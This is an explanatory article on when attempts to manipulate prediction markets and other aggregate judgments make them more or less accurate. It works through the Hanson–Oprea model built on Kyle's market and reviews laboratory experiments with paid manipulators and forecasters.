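# When attempts to game an oversight judgment make it more accurate

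## What it means for gaming to improve a judgment

An aggregate judgment is a single verdict, price or score that a system computes from the contributions of several participants. Examples include the price of a contract on a betting exchange, the verdict in a debate and the star rating of a product. An aggregate judgment serves as an oversight signal when someone relies on it to supervise a system, a person or a decision. People with a stake in the signal often try to game it. In some designs, their attempts can make it more accurate rather than less, because others can gain by correcting a distorted judgment.

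The mechanism is simplest in a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a dam opens on schedule and nothing otherwise, and the true chance is 40%. The ministry paying for the dam watches the price. To reassure the ministry, the builder buys contracts until the price reaches 55 cents. The builder is a manipulator, a participant who wants the judgment to come out a particular way, whether or not it is accurate.

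A second trader, who has visited the site and knows that the chance is 40%, sells at 55 cents. She receives 55 cents today and owes $1 if the dam opens on time. She therefore has a 60% chance of keeping the 55 cents and a 40% chance of losing 45 cents. On average she makes 0.6 × 55 − 0.4 × 45 = 15 cents per contract, which equals the gap between the price and the true chance.

The buyer on the other side loses the same 15 cents. If she sells 1,000 contracts at that price and the builder buys them all, the builder has on average paid her $150 to correct the ministry. Anyone else who bought because the price was rising shares the loss. She is a corrector, a participant who gains by making a wrong judgment more accurate. She collects her gain at settlement, the later event or ruling that decides who was right (here, the opening date). Her selling also lowers the price, so each further sale earns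 her less, and at 40 cents she has no reason to keep selling.

### Reading a price as a probability

A contract at 40 cents is a fair bet only for someone who puts the chance at 40%. People who think the chance is higher want to buy, people who think it lower want to sell, and the price comes to rest where the two sides balance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out where that is. They took traders who are cautious in a standard way (each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them). Such a trader, with wealth y and belief q, facing a price p, buys

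y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, and a negative number means a sale. With $1,000 and a belief of 40%, she would sell about 606 contracts at 55 cents but only about 202 at 45 cents. Add up everyone's orders, require that purchases equal sales, and the price equals the average belief of the traders. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the average is weighted by wealth. And if each belief is the truth plus some private noise, averaging removes much of the noise, which is the reason for caring about the price at all.

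Wolfers and Zitzewitz were replying to Manski (2004), who showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that the price can be far from traders' average belief if they care only about expected profit and stake their whole budget whenever they disagree with the price. The price then equals the share of traders whose belief is above it. If the price is 75 cents, three quarters of traders think the chance is more than 75%, but the average belief of all traders could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz accept the mathematics but regard the case as extreme. They find that when traders are ordinarily cautious and their beliefs are moderately spread, the price is usually within about a percentage point of the average belief, and the fit is worst near zero and one dollar.

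That dispute is about whether prices match beliefs. How well they match events can be measured, and it varies. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Kalshi contracts trading at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and about 69% of the time in weather. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that Kalshi sports prices match the real frequencies well in the middle of a contract's life but drift away from them as expiry approaches. Prices are therefore rough probabilities that contain errors even without manipulation.

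### Strengthen, resist, corrupt

The corrector's sales cancelled out the builder's purchases. The price the ministry sees rose from 40 cents to a misleading 55 and then returned to 40, so it is no more accurate than it was at the start.

Manipulators strengthen a judgment if its average error over many occasions is lower when they are present than when they are absent. They corrupt it if the error is higher, and the judgment resists them if the error stays about the same. Both averages are for the same design. If a market is wrong by six points on average without manipulators and by five with them, they have strengthened it, even though it is still a poor market.

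Most of the reassuring stories about prediction markets describe markets resisting manipulation. *When Will Manipulation of Public Prediction Markets Begin to Work?* (Giberson, 2010) discusses a trader on the exchange Intrade who apparently drove the price of a contract on the American health care bill from around 60 down to 35. A few hours later it was back in the 60s. A chapter by Wolfers and Zitzewitz in *Information Markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2006) reports two similar pushes against George W. Bush's re-election contract in 2004. One took the price from 63 to 49 and the other from 53 to 10, but both drops were reversed within a day.

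Reversion is the share of a manipulator's price change that other traders later undo. It was close to complete in these cases, but complete reversion only returns a price to where it started. Someone who checked the Bush contract in October while its price was pushed down saw a 10% chance for the man who won in November. Showing that manipulation improves a market would require comparing that market with a similar one in which nobody expected manipulation.

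Strengthening also refers only to accuracy. The economist Robin Hanson, in another chapter of the same collection, points out that the average error can fall while the harm from errors grows. In a market on terrorist attacks, for instance, the attackers might save their largest attacks for when the price is wrong. The market would be right more often but would miss the largest attacks.

### One attack, and the standing prospect of attacks

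Hanson is most responsible for the idea that manipulators help. In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he welcomes big-money manipulators into markets on climate change and argues that people find this hard to believe because they confuse two questions.

If everybody else's behaviour is fixed, a single attack moves the price in the direction the manipulator wants, and Hanson does not deny this. Economists call this the *ex post* view. The *ex ante* view covers what happens when traders know that somebody may attack at any time and plan accordingly.

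Hanson's chapter describes two ways traders respond to the prospect of manipulation. They bet more on what they already know, since they expect to win more. If they have enough money between them, this cancels the extra noise and leaves the average error unchanged. They also put more effort into research, because knowledge is now more profitable. The argument that manipulation improves accuracy therefore depends on this extra research.

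Suppose there are many markets like the one on the dam, each with a price that is normally wrong by 3 cents. A corrector can trade 500 contracts in any of them, but must first spend $20 on research to find the true chance. An ordinary error would earn her only $15, so she doesn't trade. Now suppose manipulators push the error to 15 cents in one market out of every ten, and she can't tell in advance which one. Correcting an attacked market would earn her $75, so her average earnings per market, before the cost of research, would be 0.9 × $15 + 0.1 × $75 = $21. That is more than the $20 cost, so she researches every market and corrects the ordinary errors as well as the ones the manipulators caused. If she could identify the attacked markets from their price charts, she would research only those, and the others would keep their 3-cent errors.

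If manipulators attack only one market in twenty, the average falls to $18. She stays out again, and the mean error rises from 3 cents to 3.6. In this example, attacks make the markets more accurate only when they are frequent. The example overstates her profit, since her own trades would move the price and rivals would take a share, but the effect of attacks would still depend on how often they come.

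Manipulators, like careless gamblers, are useful here because they are noise traders, whose orders carry no information about the true value. Wolfers and Zitzewitz explain in their chapter that a market needs such traders because if everyone trades purely for expected profit, nobody has a reason to take the other side, and trading stops.

*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. Market makers, who post standing offers for others to accept, earned 1.91 cents per contract in markets about a named person or company, where insiders are most likely to trade, and 0.82 cents in markets on broad matters such as stock indices. They earned more despite the insiders because the public overpaid for "yes" by more than enough to cover what the insiders won. This supports the claim that uninformed money keeps other people trading, but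 that money did not make these prices accurate. "Yes" cost more than it was worth at every price level, and traders can profit from such an error for a long time without correcting it.

In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) formalized the argument in a model in which manipulators can raise average accuracy. Hanson cautions that this result is not guaranteed, because the theory relies on assumptions and the evidence does not cover every situation.

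### Five questions for any design

Markets are one of several designs. In some, people back their claims with deposits that a challenger can win. Others rely on debates between AI systems, bounties or crowd ratings. In each design, the answers to the same five questions determine whether correctors take part and whether they succeed.

1. Does correcting pay more when the error is larger? In the dam market, an error of 15 cents brings three times as much per contract as an error of 5 cents. The cautious trader with $1,000 would also sell three times as many contracts, so if the price held still her expected profit would rise ninefold, from about $10 to about $91. Costs set a floor. In the model in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's chapter, people trade only when the gap between their estimate and the price exceeds the cost of trading, and a small distortion can sit there undisturbed. A flat fee for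 each correction would give nobody a special reason to go after the worst errors.

2. Can correctors tell gaming from real information? In early 2026 the price of a Kalshi contract on Jeff Bezos attending the Super Bowl fell from roughly 70 cents to 30. Students who had heard about the family's plans were betting against it, as Bartlett and O'Hara recount, and the contract settled at "no". On a chart, that fall would have looked a good deal like the one in Intrade's health care contract, and anyone who "corrected" it lost money. A clever manipulator will encourage the mistake. Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, analyse one who does not care about losses, and find that the best strategy is to imitate a trader who has received very strong news.

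3. Do correctors have independent knowledge, money and time? A trader who takes the 55 cents as news about the dam cannot correct it. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with one rich, biased trader. The distortion grew with that trader's share of all the capital in the market, and it lasted longer when the others followed the price or were slow to update their beliefs. The model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) points the same way: more traders, and less scope for learning from the price, should make a market harder to move. Money can be short even when knowledge is not. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange, capped positions at $500, and its price for Bush winning the popular vote often differed from a rival exchange's by enough for a riskless profit, though only a small one. As for time,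 a correction that arrives after the ministry has acted is of no use to the ministry.

4. Is settlement beyond the manipulator's reach? Suppose the builder can hold an opening ceremony at a half-finished dam and the exchange will accept it, so that the chance of a payout is really 60%. The corrector who sold at 55 cents now loses 5 cents a contract on average, although she was right about the dam. A price can also change the event it concerns. Abe Othman, the blogger whom Giberson was answering, feared that a falling price on the health care bill could one day frighten off wavering legislators and so make itself correct. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) keeps the rigging of settlement apart from the pushing of prices, which earlier research had mostly found harmless to accuracy.

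5. Does a failed attempt cost the manipulator anything? Giberson's answer for markets is that a manipulator never buys a price, only rents it, and that the rent goes up as informed traders arrive. To hold the dam contract at 55 cents the builder has to keep buying whatever the correctors sell. Where an attempt is free, the manipulator can simply try again tomorrow, and no lost stake is left over to pay whoever puts the judgment right. A cost that frightens every manipulator away has a drawback of its own, though, if Hanson is right about research. The corrector who spent $20 on each market did so because she expected to find, now and then, a builder willing to lose $75.

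## The economic model in which a manipulator raises accuracy

In July 2003, American newspapers reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was planning a Policy Analysis Market, an exchange for bets on geopolitical risk. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes mostly dry contracts, such as bets on indices of civil stability and economic health or on the growth of Egypt's non-oil output over the next year. But the headlines were about betting on terrorism, and the Bush administration disowned the plan almost as soon as it became public.

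In *Terrorism*, an article for the *Los Angeles Times*, Joseph Stiglitz (2003) described a dilemma for the market's designers. If trading is anonymous, somebody can manipulate the price, especially when few people take part, and leave the government falsely reassured or alarmed. If trading is not anonymous, anyone with real knowledge of terrorism will be reluctant to trade on it. The market would not have let people bet on the time or place of an attack, but the warning about manipulation applies to any market a government consults.

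Hanson, who had helped design the Policy Analysis Market, and the economist Ryan Oprea addressed the manipulation charge in a March 2004 working paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*. They reported that more uncertainty about a manipulator's aims makes prices more accurate. *Economica* published the paper in 2009 under a softer title, with "Can Aid" in place of "Increase".

### Kyle's market in one round

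Both versions adapt a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) explains that the model has three types of player. An informed trader has private knowledge of what a contract is worth, noise traders lack that knowledge and trade at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the flow of orders. A single round of trading is simple enough to solve by hand.

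The contract's value is v. For the dam contract, v is the chance, in dollars, of an on-time opening that a thorough investigation would find. Everyone knows the average value, p0, and the standard deviation, s_v, which measures how far v typically lies from that average. The informed trader knows v itself and orders x contracts, where a negative x is a sale. The noise traders' orders total u, which averages zero and has standard deviation s_u. The market maker sees only the total, x + u. Competition from other market makers forces him to set the price at his best estimate of v given that total.

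Suppose he raises the price by λ dollars for each contract of net buying:

price = p0 + λ(x + u)

The noise averages zero, so the informed trader expects to pay p0 + λx and to earn x(v − p0 − λx). A bigger order collects the margin on more contracts but also shrinks the margin. Her profit is highest at

x = (v − p0) / 2λ

which on average moves the price halfway from p0 to v.

The market maker knows that she trades this way. His best λ is the slope of a regression of v on the total order, meaning the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the order. Writing β for 1/2λ, the number of contracts she orders per dollar of mispricing, that slope is

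λ = β s_v² / (β² s_v² + s_u²)

The two conditions hold together only if β = s_u / s_v and λ = s_v / 2s_u. Substituting these values gives the two quantities that matter for manipulation:

informed trader's average profit = s_v × s_u / 2

variance of the price error = s_v² / 2

The informed trader's profit grows with the noise, but the price error does not depend on it. When the noise doubles, the market maker reacts half as strongly to each order. This makes trading cheaper for the informed trader, so she doubles her order. The market maker then sees the same ratio of information to noise as before, so the price error stays the same.

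### What extra noise pays for

That result assumes that somebody is already informed. Usually somebody has to pay to become informed, and then the amount of noise does matter.

If s_v = $0.10 and s_u = 100 contracts, an informed trader would earn 0.10 × 100 / 2 = $5 on average. If the research costs $8, nobody does it, so the price stays at p0 and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 10 cents.

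If manipulators join the market with unpredictable orders that have a standard deviation of 173 contracts, the total noise rises to √(100² + 173²), or about 200 contracts, because the variances of independent orders add. The informed trader's profit rises to $10, so somebody now pays the $8, keeps $2, and trades. By drawing in an informed trader, the manipulators reduce the typical error to 10/√2, or about 7 cents.

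The manipulators also pay most of the $10. The market maker breaks even, so the money comes from the other traders in proportion to the variance of their orders: $7.50 from the manipulators and $2.50 from the ordinary noise traders.

Smaller manipulators would have achieved nothing. If their orders had a standard deviation below about 125, total noise would stay under 160 contracts, research would still lose money, and the error would still be 10 cents. Beyond 160, further noise makes no difference to accuracy until there is enough to support a second researcher, whose competition pushes the price closer to v. When n people buy the same information, each earns s_v s_u / ((n + 1)√n), and the typical error is s_v / √(n + 1). At $8 a head, that gives:

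| Total noise (standard deviation, contracts) | People who buy the information | Typical price error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 160 | None | 10.0 cents |
| 160 to 339 | One | 7.1 cents |
| 340 to 554 | Two | 5.8 cents |
| 555 to 799 | Three | 5.0 cents |

The model above simplifies Hanson and Oprea's. It assumes that research gives perfect knowledge, that informed traders can trade as much as they like, and that the market maker can see whether anyone has done the research. Without the last assumption, the top row of the table would not hold. A market maker who believed that nobody was informed would keep his price fixed whatever the orders, so someone who did the research in secret could trade against him without limit.

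### A manipulator with a target

Real manipulators rarely push prices at random. The dam's builder, for example, wants a high price, and everyone knows it. Hanson and Oprea therefore give their manipulator a target price and a quadratic preference for prices near it, so a price 10 cents off target bothers him four times as much as one 5 cents off. He weighs this against his trading losses. The other traders are unsure of his target.

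Their first result is that the average target has no effect on prices. In the one-round market, with total noise of 200, the market maker moves the price by one cent for every 40 contracts. Suppose everyone expects the builder to buy 200 contracts for show. The market maker subtracts 200 from the total before drawing any conclusion from it, so those purchases don't move the price. If the builder buys nothing, the total is 200 lower than expected. The market maker takes that as bad news about the dam and lowers the price by 5 cents, so the builder has to buy just to keep the price from falling.

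The algebra separates the two parts of his order. Let the manipulator maximize his trading profit minus k(price − t)², where t is his target, t̄ is the average target that others expect, and k measures how much he cares. His best order is

2k(t̄ − p0) + k(t − t̄) / (1 + kλ)

The market maker allows for the first part in full. Only the second part, the surprise, moves the price, and it averages zero.

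James Miceli, a candidate in a special election for Congress, urged visitors to his campaign website to buy shares in his victory on Inkling, a play-money exchange. His aim of raising the price was obvious. *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* reports that the appeal had not succeeded when Giberson checked the price. One play-money market is weak evidence, but the result is what the model predicts when someone tries to manipulate a market openly.

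The second result is that greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target, t, can raise average accuracy. This uncertainty increases the surprise part of the manipulator's orders. Like the noise in the table, this raises the return on being informed, which gives traders more incentive to become informed. Entirely predictable orders would not add to that incentive.

One reader of *Rah Price Manipulators* asked how an insider with genuine news could move a price if manipulators can't. In a single round both can, because the market maker cannot tell their orders apart. An order for 40 contracts moves the price by a cent whoever sends it. Over many rounds, though, only the insider's orders go in the same direction as the true value.

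This bears on Stiglitz's dilemma, because the anonymity that lets the manipulator in also makes him useful. If the market maker could see the builder's name on an order, he would fill it without moving the price, the builder would lose nothing on average, and there would be no extra money to pay for research.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The traders have to be right on average about what manipulators want. Suppose they expect the builder, on average, to buy as many contracts as he sells, but he buys 200 more. The price is then 5 cents too high on average. An informed trader who notices will sell against him, but a lone one removes only half of the bias, because selling more would reduce her profit on each contract. If nobody notices, the typical error rises from 7.1 cents to 8.7, which is still below the 10 cents of a market with no research. Once the steady bias exceeds about 7 cents,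 the error is larger than it would be with no research.

It can be hard for traders to guess even which direction a manipulator is pushing the price. In 2007, Intrade's contract on Hillary Clinton becoming president jumped to about 40 cents after months between 20 and 30. Giberson quotes a column by the economist Tim Harford, who wondered whether the buyer was her own camp, a rival who wanted to make her look like a manipulator, or neither. The price was back in the mid-20s by early July. If traders are as likely to mistake a supporter for a saboteur as the reverse, their errors cancel over many episodes, which is all the theory requires. There is little reason to expect this in a new market, where traders have no earlier episodes to learn from.

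Correctors also need enough money to trade more when manipulators add noise. In Kyle's model, the informed trader doubles her order when the noise doubles. Suppose she was already informed, so the price error was 7.1 cents, but she can't afford to trade more than before. If manipulators raise the noise from 100 contracts to 200, the error rises to 8.9 cents. The same manipulation can therefore make the price more or less accurate, depending on who trades against it.

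Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined two years of transactions in Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential election and found that one well-funded trader had sustained a manipulation with modest success. The market's forecasts were still accurate, so an expensive campaign need not ruin a market, but this case doesn't show whether the forecasts would have been better without the manipulation. In the laboratory, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*) found that a determined, well-funded manipulator can mislead the people who rely on the price.

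In Christoph Siemroth's model of an election market, traders begin with an opinion, which may be biased, and decide whether to pay for better information. A few rich traders are enough to move the price in the right direction, because those who can bet the most gain the most from being informed. They don't have to learn anything from the price. In a rival model, traders do take the price as evidence, so a manipulator's push can lead them to move the price further in the same direction.

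This process cannot start if information costs too much. If the research in the example cost $12 instead of $8, the profit from trading against 200 contracts of noise would not cover it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, accept that free entry and affordable research make manipulation more expensive. But they point out that a company running an internal market may want to restrict entry to keep the forecast to itself, and that a handful of employees may find it too costly to become informed.

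They also describe a market in which almost everybody is a manipulator. Suppose an industry opens a market on which technical standard to adopt, and the traders are the firms that stand to gain or lose from the choice. The market becomes an auction if there are no limits on how much each firm may hold, and a vote if there are. Either may be a reasonable way to choose a standard, but the price is no longer a forecast. In Hanson and Oprea's terms, there is plenty of noise but there are no other traders left for it to attract.

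Kyle's market maker is also more robust than a real one. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the market maker has limited wealth and dislikes risk, so he lowers his price when he already holds a large position. Lopsided buying or selling can then push the price away from the true probability, even if he knows that probability exactly. Perfectly informed correctors can also harm this market. The market maker loses money to them, so he widens the gap between his buying and selling prices, which drives casual traders away. If there are too many insiders and trading costs are high, he will buy only at zero and sell only at a dollar, and trading ends.

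Policy markets are more likely to suffer from too little noise trading. The betting exchange Tradesports listed a few contracts like those planned for the Policy Analysis Market, including one on whether a Palestinian state would exist by 2005, and they did poorly. Wolfers and Zitzewitz observe that trading falls off quickly as a subject becomes more technical. In a passage quoted in *Prediction Markets "Fail" To Mooch*, they and Erik Snowberg attribute most failures of prediction markets to a lack of noise traders, which weakens the incentive to discover information. Hanson and Oprea's argument is strongest for these markets. Gamblers trade for entertainment and won't bet on Egyptian output figures, but such a market could still attract a manipulator because a decision depends on its price.

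Finally, the model assumes honest settlement, since v is given. Wolfers and Zitzewitz imagine a market on crime in Baghdad, which would have to settle on reported crime, a figure that people with a stake in the outcome might be able to influence.

### The objection that accuracy isn't everything

The Clinton episode also started an argument about whether better prices would settle concerns about manipulation. In *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market’s Friend*, Giberson agreed with Hanson and Oprea about the long run but conceded that the possibility of manipulation casts some doubt on every price, since any one may reflect somebody's campaign rather than the traders' beliefs.

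Eric Zitzewitz replied in "Is Manipulation Good for a Prediction Market? Accuracy Isn't Everything", a post on the group blog Midas Oracle. Giberson answered with "What should be Done about Manipulation of Prediction Markets?", which moved the discussion from whether manipulation helps to what to do about it.

*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* provides experimental support for this caveat. Participants acting as managors had to base decisions on a market that somebody might be manipulating. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. Even when nobody was manipulating, suspicion led them to choose worse policies. An oversight signal can therefore become more accurate but less useful. In the worked example, the error falls by about three cents, but a ministry that has stopped looking at the price doesn't benefit.

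Measuring only accuracy also misses who loses money. Before the manipulators arrive, the ordinary noise traders in the example trade at fair odds and on average lose nothing. Afterwards, they lose $2.50 a round to the researcher whom the manipulators attracted.

Macey and Enriques (2026) point out that the information in prediction markets' prices is the main thing these markets produce for society. A regulator who wanted to protect that information by punishing manipulators would first have to identify them. According to Giberson's summary of American commodities law, proving manipulation requires showing that the accused could move the price, intended to, and caused an artificial price. He doubted that even someone with the full trading records could distinguish a rich manipulator from a rich trader who honestly disagrees with everyone else.

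## Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

In a laboratory market, an economist pays the manipulators, so she knows who they are. She also knows what she told each trader, so she can work out what a fully informative price would have been, and she can run the same market without manipulators for comparison. She can therefore directly test Hanson and Oprea's prediction that uncertainty about a manipulator's aims can make prices more accurate.

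In each experiment, volunteers, mostly students, trade an asset whose value the experimenter has drawn at random. Some or all of them get a private clue about that value. Anyone can post a bid (an offer to buy at a stated price) or an ask (an offer to sell), or accept someone else's offer. When trading closes, the asset pays its true value in laboratory money, which the experimenter later exchanges for cash.

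### Manipulators who kept their trading losses

Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, adapted an older design in which the asset has three possible values. They ruled out one wrong value for half the traders and the other wrong value for the rest, so the traders could identify the true value only by combining their information. In the manipulation sessions, some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price, so the others knew which way they would push the price.

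These manipulators bid more, but prices stayed as accurate as before because the other traders adjusted the prices they would accept. A trader who knows that some bids are inflated can sell to a high bidder without raising her own estimate. This fits the part of the theory in which traders discount manipulation they expect.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added people in the position of the ministry in the dam example, who had no information of their own and had to forecast from the market. Tila and Porter (2008), in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, describe the set-up. Each session had eight traders, five forecasters and 16 rounds, and the team ran three sessions with manipulators and three without. A ticket was worth 0 or 100 with equal chance, and each trader's clue pointed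 to the right value two times in three. If n of the eight clues point to 100, the ticket's expected value is

100 / (1 + 2^(8 − 2n))

One favourable clue on its own makes the ticket worth 67. Five favourable clues out of eight make it worth 80, and six make it worth 94. All eight clues together split evenly about 17% of the time, and the majority is wrong about 9% of the time.

In the manipulation sessions, four of the eight traders received a target of 0 or 100, which matched the truth in half the rounds. Each earned a bonus of 200 minus twice the gap between the target and the forecasters' average prediction, so each forecaster they won over added 40 to the bonus. They also kept their ordinary trading profits and losses. They raised the average price by seven points when the target was 100 but didn't move it when the target was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the forecasts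 got worse.

Comparing three sessions with manipulators to three without could easily miss a moderate effect, and a later analysis suggests that there was one. Tila and Porter measured how often forecasters made the same call as someone who had seen all eight clues. They estimated from a regression that, when the clues were unanimous, forecasters who watched the trading live made that call about 89% of the time without manipulators and 82% with them. The effect of manipulators in the regression is statistically significant, although the paper repeats the earlier finding that they did no harm.

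Manipulation hurt forecasters much more when they saw less of the market. Tila and Porter recruited new forecasters and showed them a chart of completed trades and only the last bid and ask. Without manipulators, these forecasters were right about 83% of the time when the clues were unanimous. With manipulators, they did no better than chance, however strong the clues, and letting them decide in groups of three didn't help. The live forecasters could watch the manipulators' bids and asks arrive. Most people who consult a real prediction market look at a price chart, much as the new forecasters did.

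Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, used a robot as the manipulator. The robot had no information about the asset, bought ten shares early in each period and sold them before the close. The 432 students traded in 36 sessions of twelve, half of which included the robot. Students in those sessions knew that an uninformed robot was trading but not how it was programmed. In some sessions four students knew the asset's exact value, and in others six or all twelve had partial clues.

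The robot never affected the final price. It raised the average price over the period only when the asset had its lowest value and some students knew that value exactly. In those sessions, other traders could mistake the robot's early buying for an insider's. Veiga and Vorsatz also considered whether the robot might make prices more accurate when the asset had its highest value, by adding a buyer to a market that would otherwise price it too low, but they found no such effect.

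The robot usually made money. When it was present, informed students as a group tended to earn more and uninformed students less. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on a higher reward for being informed. The reward did tend to be higher here, but the money came from uninformed students rather than from the manipulator, and nobody could respond to the reward by getting more information.

### Manipulators with nothing to lose

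Deck and colleagues set out to give manipulators the best chance of success. They kept the eight traders, the asset worth 0 or 100 and the clues that were right two times in three, and ran three sessions of 20 three-minute periods, each with a different setup. In the baseline session, every trader started each period with 300 units of cash. In another, every trader started with 450, to test whether extra cash alone would change the results. In the manipulation session, traders again started with 300, but in 16 of the 20 periods they were joined by a manipulator with 1,200, a third of all the cash.

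The manipulator knew the asset's true value. His pay depended only on how badly the forecasters did, not on his trading profits or losses. Each forecaster divided 100 units between the two outcomes, under a payment rule that made it worthwhile to put more units on an outcome the more likely it seemed. The manipulator earned $6.25 for the period if the forecasters put an average of 50 units on the wrong outcome, and $12.50 if they put all 100 on it. Traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be active, but not when.

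The correlation between the average price and the price justified by the pooled clues was 0.69 in the baseline session, 0.59 in the session with extra cash, and 0.02 in the manipulation session. Ten forecasters watched each of the first two sessions, and their bets followed the clues. Thirty watched the manipulation session. The ten with no previous experience tended to bet against the truth, with a correlation of −0.51, and the bets of the other twenty were unrelated to it.

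The manipulators mostly made prices less informative rather than pushing them to the wrong extreme. They took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the bids and asks, and in about half of their periods they mainly accepted other people's offers. In one period near the end, the manipulator took part in 82% of the trades and kept the price flat. The offers left on the screen were therefore still informative. Asks outnumbered bids by 4.0 on average when the asset was worthless and by 1.9 when it was worth 100. The five forecasters who earned most followed this balance and ignored the price, while the five who earned least followed the price.

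The most damaging finding for the theory is that the manipulators made money on their trades in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active. Ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their cash in those periods. In the dam example, the builder loses money to the corrector because he buys at prices above the true chance. A manipulator who knows the true value, however, can lose money only if he chooses to. He is an insider with an extra motive, so traders whose clues may be wrong have little to gain by trading against him.

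An obvious weakness of this experiment is that it had only one session of each kind. Every correlation therefore describes a single group of eight traders, and the group that faced manipulators may have been unusually bad at trading. Having many forecasters doesn't solve this, because they were all watching the same market.

### What suspicion does to the people who read the price

*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, by Lawrence Choo, Todd Kaplan and Ro'i Zultan, reports an experiment with more sessions and a market that worked very well when nobody tried to manipulate it. Each of the 14 sessions had eight traders, four managers and 14 trading periods. One of three states was true, and the traders could buy and sell three assets, one for each state. An asset paid 10 if its state was true and nothing otherwise. Four traders received information that ruled out one of the false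 states, and the other four received information that ruled out the second.

Without manipulators, prices should reveal the answer quickly. Suppose X is true, four of the eight traders can rule out Y, and the other four can rule out Z. All eight will buy X, but only four will buy Y and four will buy Z, so X becomes the most expensive and all the traders can work out why.

In about half the periods, two members of the group that could rule out Y became manipulators. They earned 1,000 if the managers chose the policy suited to Y, and lost 400 if the managers chose the right policy. If they bid only for Y, six traders want X, six want Y and two want Z. The price of Z collapses, and the two honest members of their group can infer that X is true. The other four traders never had a reason to doubt Y, so they cannot tell whether X or Y is true. On this analysis, two manipulators among eight traders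 can hide the truth but cannot make a false state look more likely than the true one.

Markets with manipulators were somewhat less accurate. The true state's asset had the highest price in 75% of markets when the experimenters had announced that manipulators were present, and in 68% when the other participants knew only that there was a 50% chance of this. Without manipulators, the figures were 93% and 95%. The manipulators still profited, averaging over 600 a period, compared with the 250 they would have earned if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly.

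The managers saw the prices and voted on a policy. The right policy earned each of them 400, a wrong one cost 400, and keeping the status quo earned 100. A manager should therefore back a policy only if she is more than 62.5% sure of it. Prices were accurate enough to meet that threshold even with manipulators in the market. Always backing the highest-priced asset would have earned about 200 per period when the experimenters had announced the manipulators and about 140 when they had not. The managers' own votes were worth less than the 100 they could have earned by ignoring the market and keeping the status quo.

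Voters went wrong partly by voting against the market prices. When they knew that manipulators were present, they cast 30% of their votes for a policy other than the one the prices favoured. This was often a mistake, since the top price indicated the true state 14 times out of 15 in markets where it was at least four times the next one.

Suspicion also reduced earnings when it was unfounded. In markets with no manipulators, where the managers did not know whether there were any, following the price would have earned 374 a period, close to the maximum of 400, while the managers' votes were worth 237. They adopted the right policy in 76% of these markets, compared with 93% when they knew there were no manipulators.

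### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Did manipulators bear their trading losses? | Direction of the push | What the traders' pooled clues revealed | Accuracy with manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter | Yes | Always up | The exact value | Held |
| Oprea and colleagues | Yes | Up or down, depending on the round | The likelier value | Held for live observers in the original analysis, slightly lower in a later one |
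| Veiga and Vorsatz | The robot ignored them | Up, then down | The exact value | Final price held |
| Deck and colleagues | No | Up or down, depending on the truth | The likelier value | Collapsed |
| *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* | Yes, but the bonus was far larger | Towards one of two false states | The exact state | Fell from 93–95% to 68–75% |

The manipulators' share of the money doesn't explain how much harm they did. In the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, manipulators were half the traders and held half the cash, yet they did the least harm of the three groups whose pay depended on misleading an audience. The manipulator who wrecked the market had a third of the cash, and the two who misled the managers had a quarter.

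The manipulators' potential gain, relative to what they could lose by trading, fits the results much better. Oprea and colleagues offered a bonus of at most 200 to manipulators whose cash and tickets were worth 300 on average. Four manipulators shared the same target, so each was better off if the others paid to push the price toward it. In the experiment with managers, a manipulator with cash and assets worth 250 stood to gain 1,400 if the false policy was adopted instead of the right one. Deck and colleagues removed the manipulators' trading losses.

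It probably also mattered that the manipulator had much more money than any other trader. At a price of 50, an ordinary trader in the Deck experiment could buy or sell six shares before her cash ran out, while the manipulator could trade 24. Suppose each honest trader acts only on her own clue. If five clues are right and three are wrong, the honest traders' combined trades come to a net 12 shares in the right direction. They can match the manipulator only if at least six of the eight clues are right.

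More information among honest traders was not enough to protect a market. All eight ordinary traders in the Deck experiment were honest and had clues, whereas manipulators held four of the eight clues in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues. The managers' market failed in about a quarter to a third of cases even though its six honest traders together knew the answer. What the manipulator knows seems to matter more. The manipulators in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues had the same fallible clues as everybody else, so honest traders could hope to profit from trading with them.

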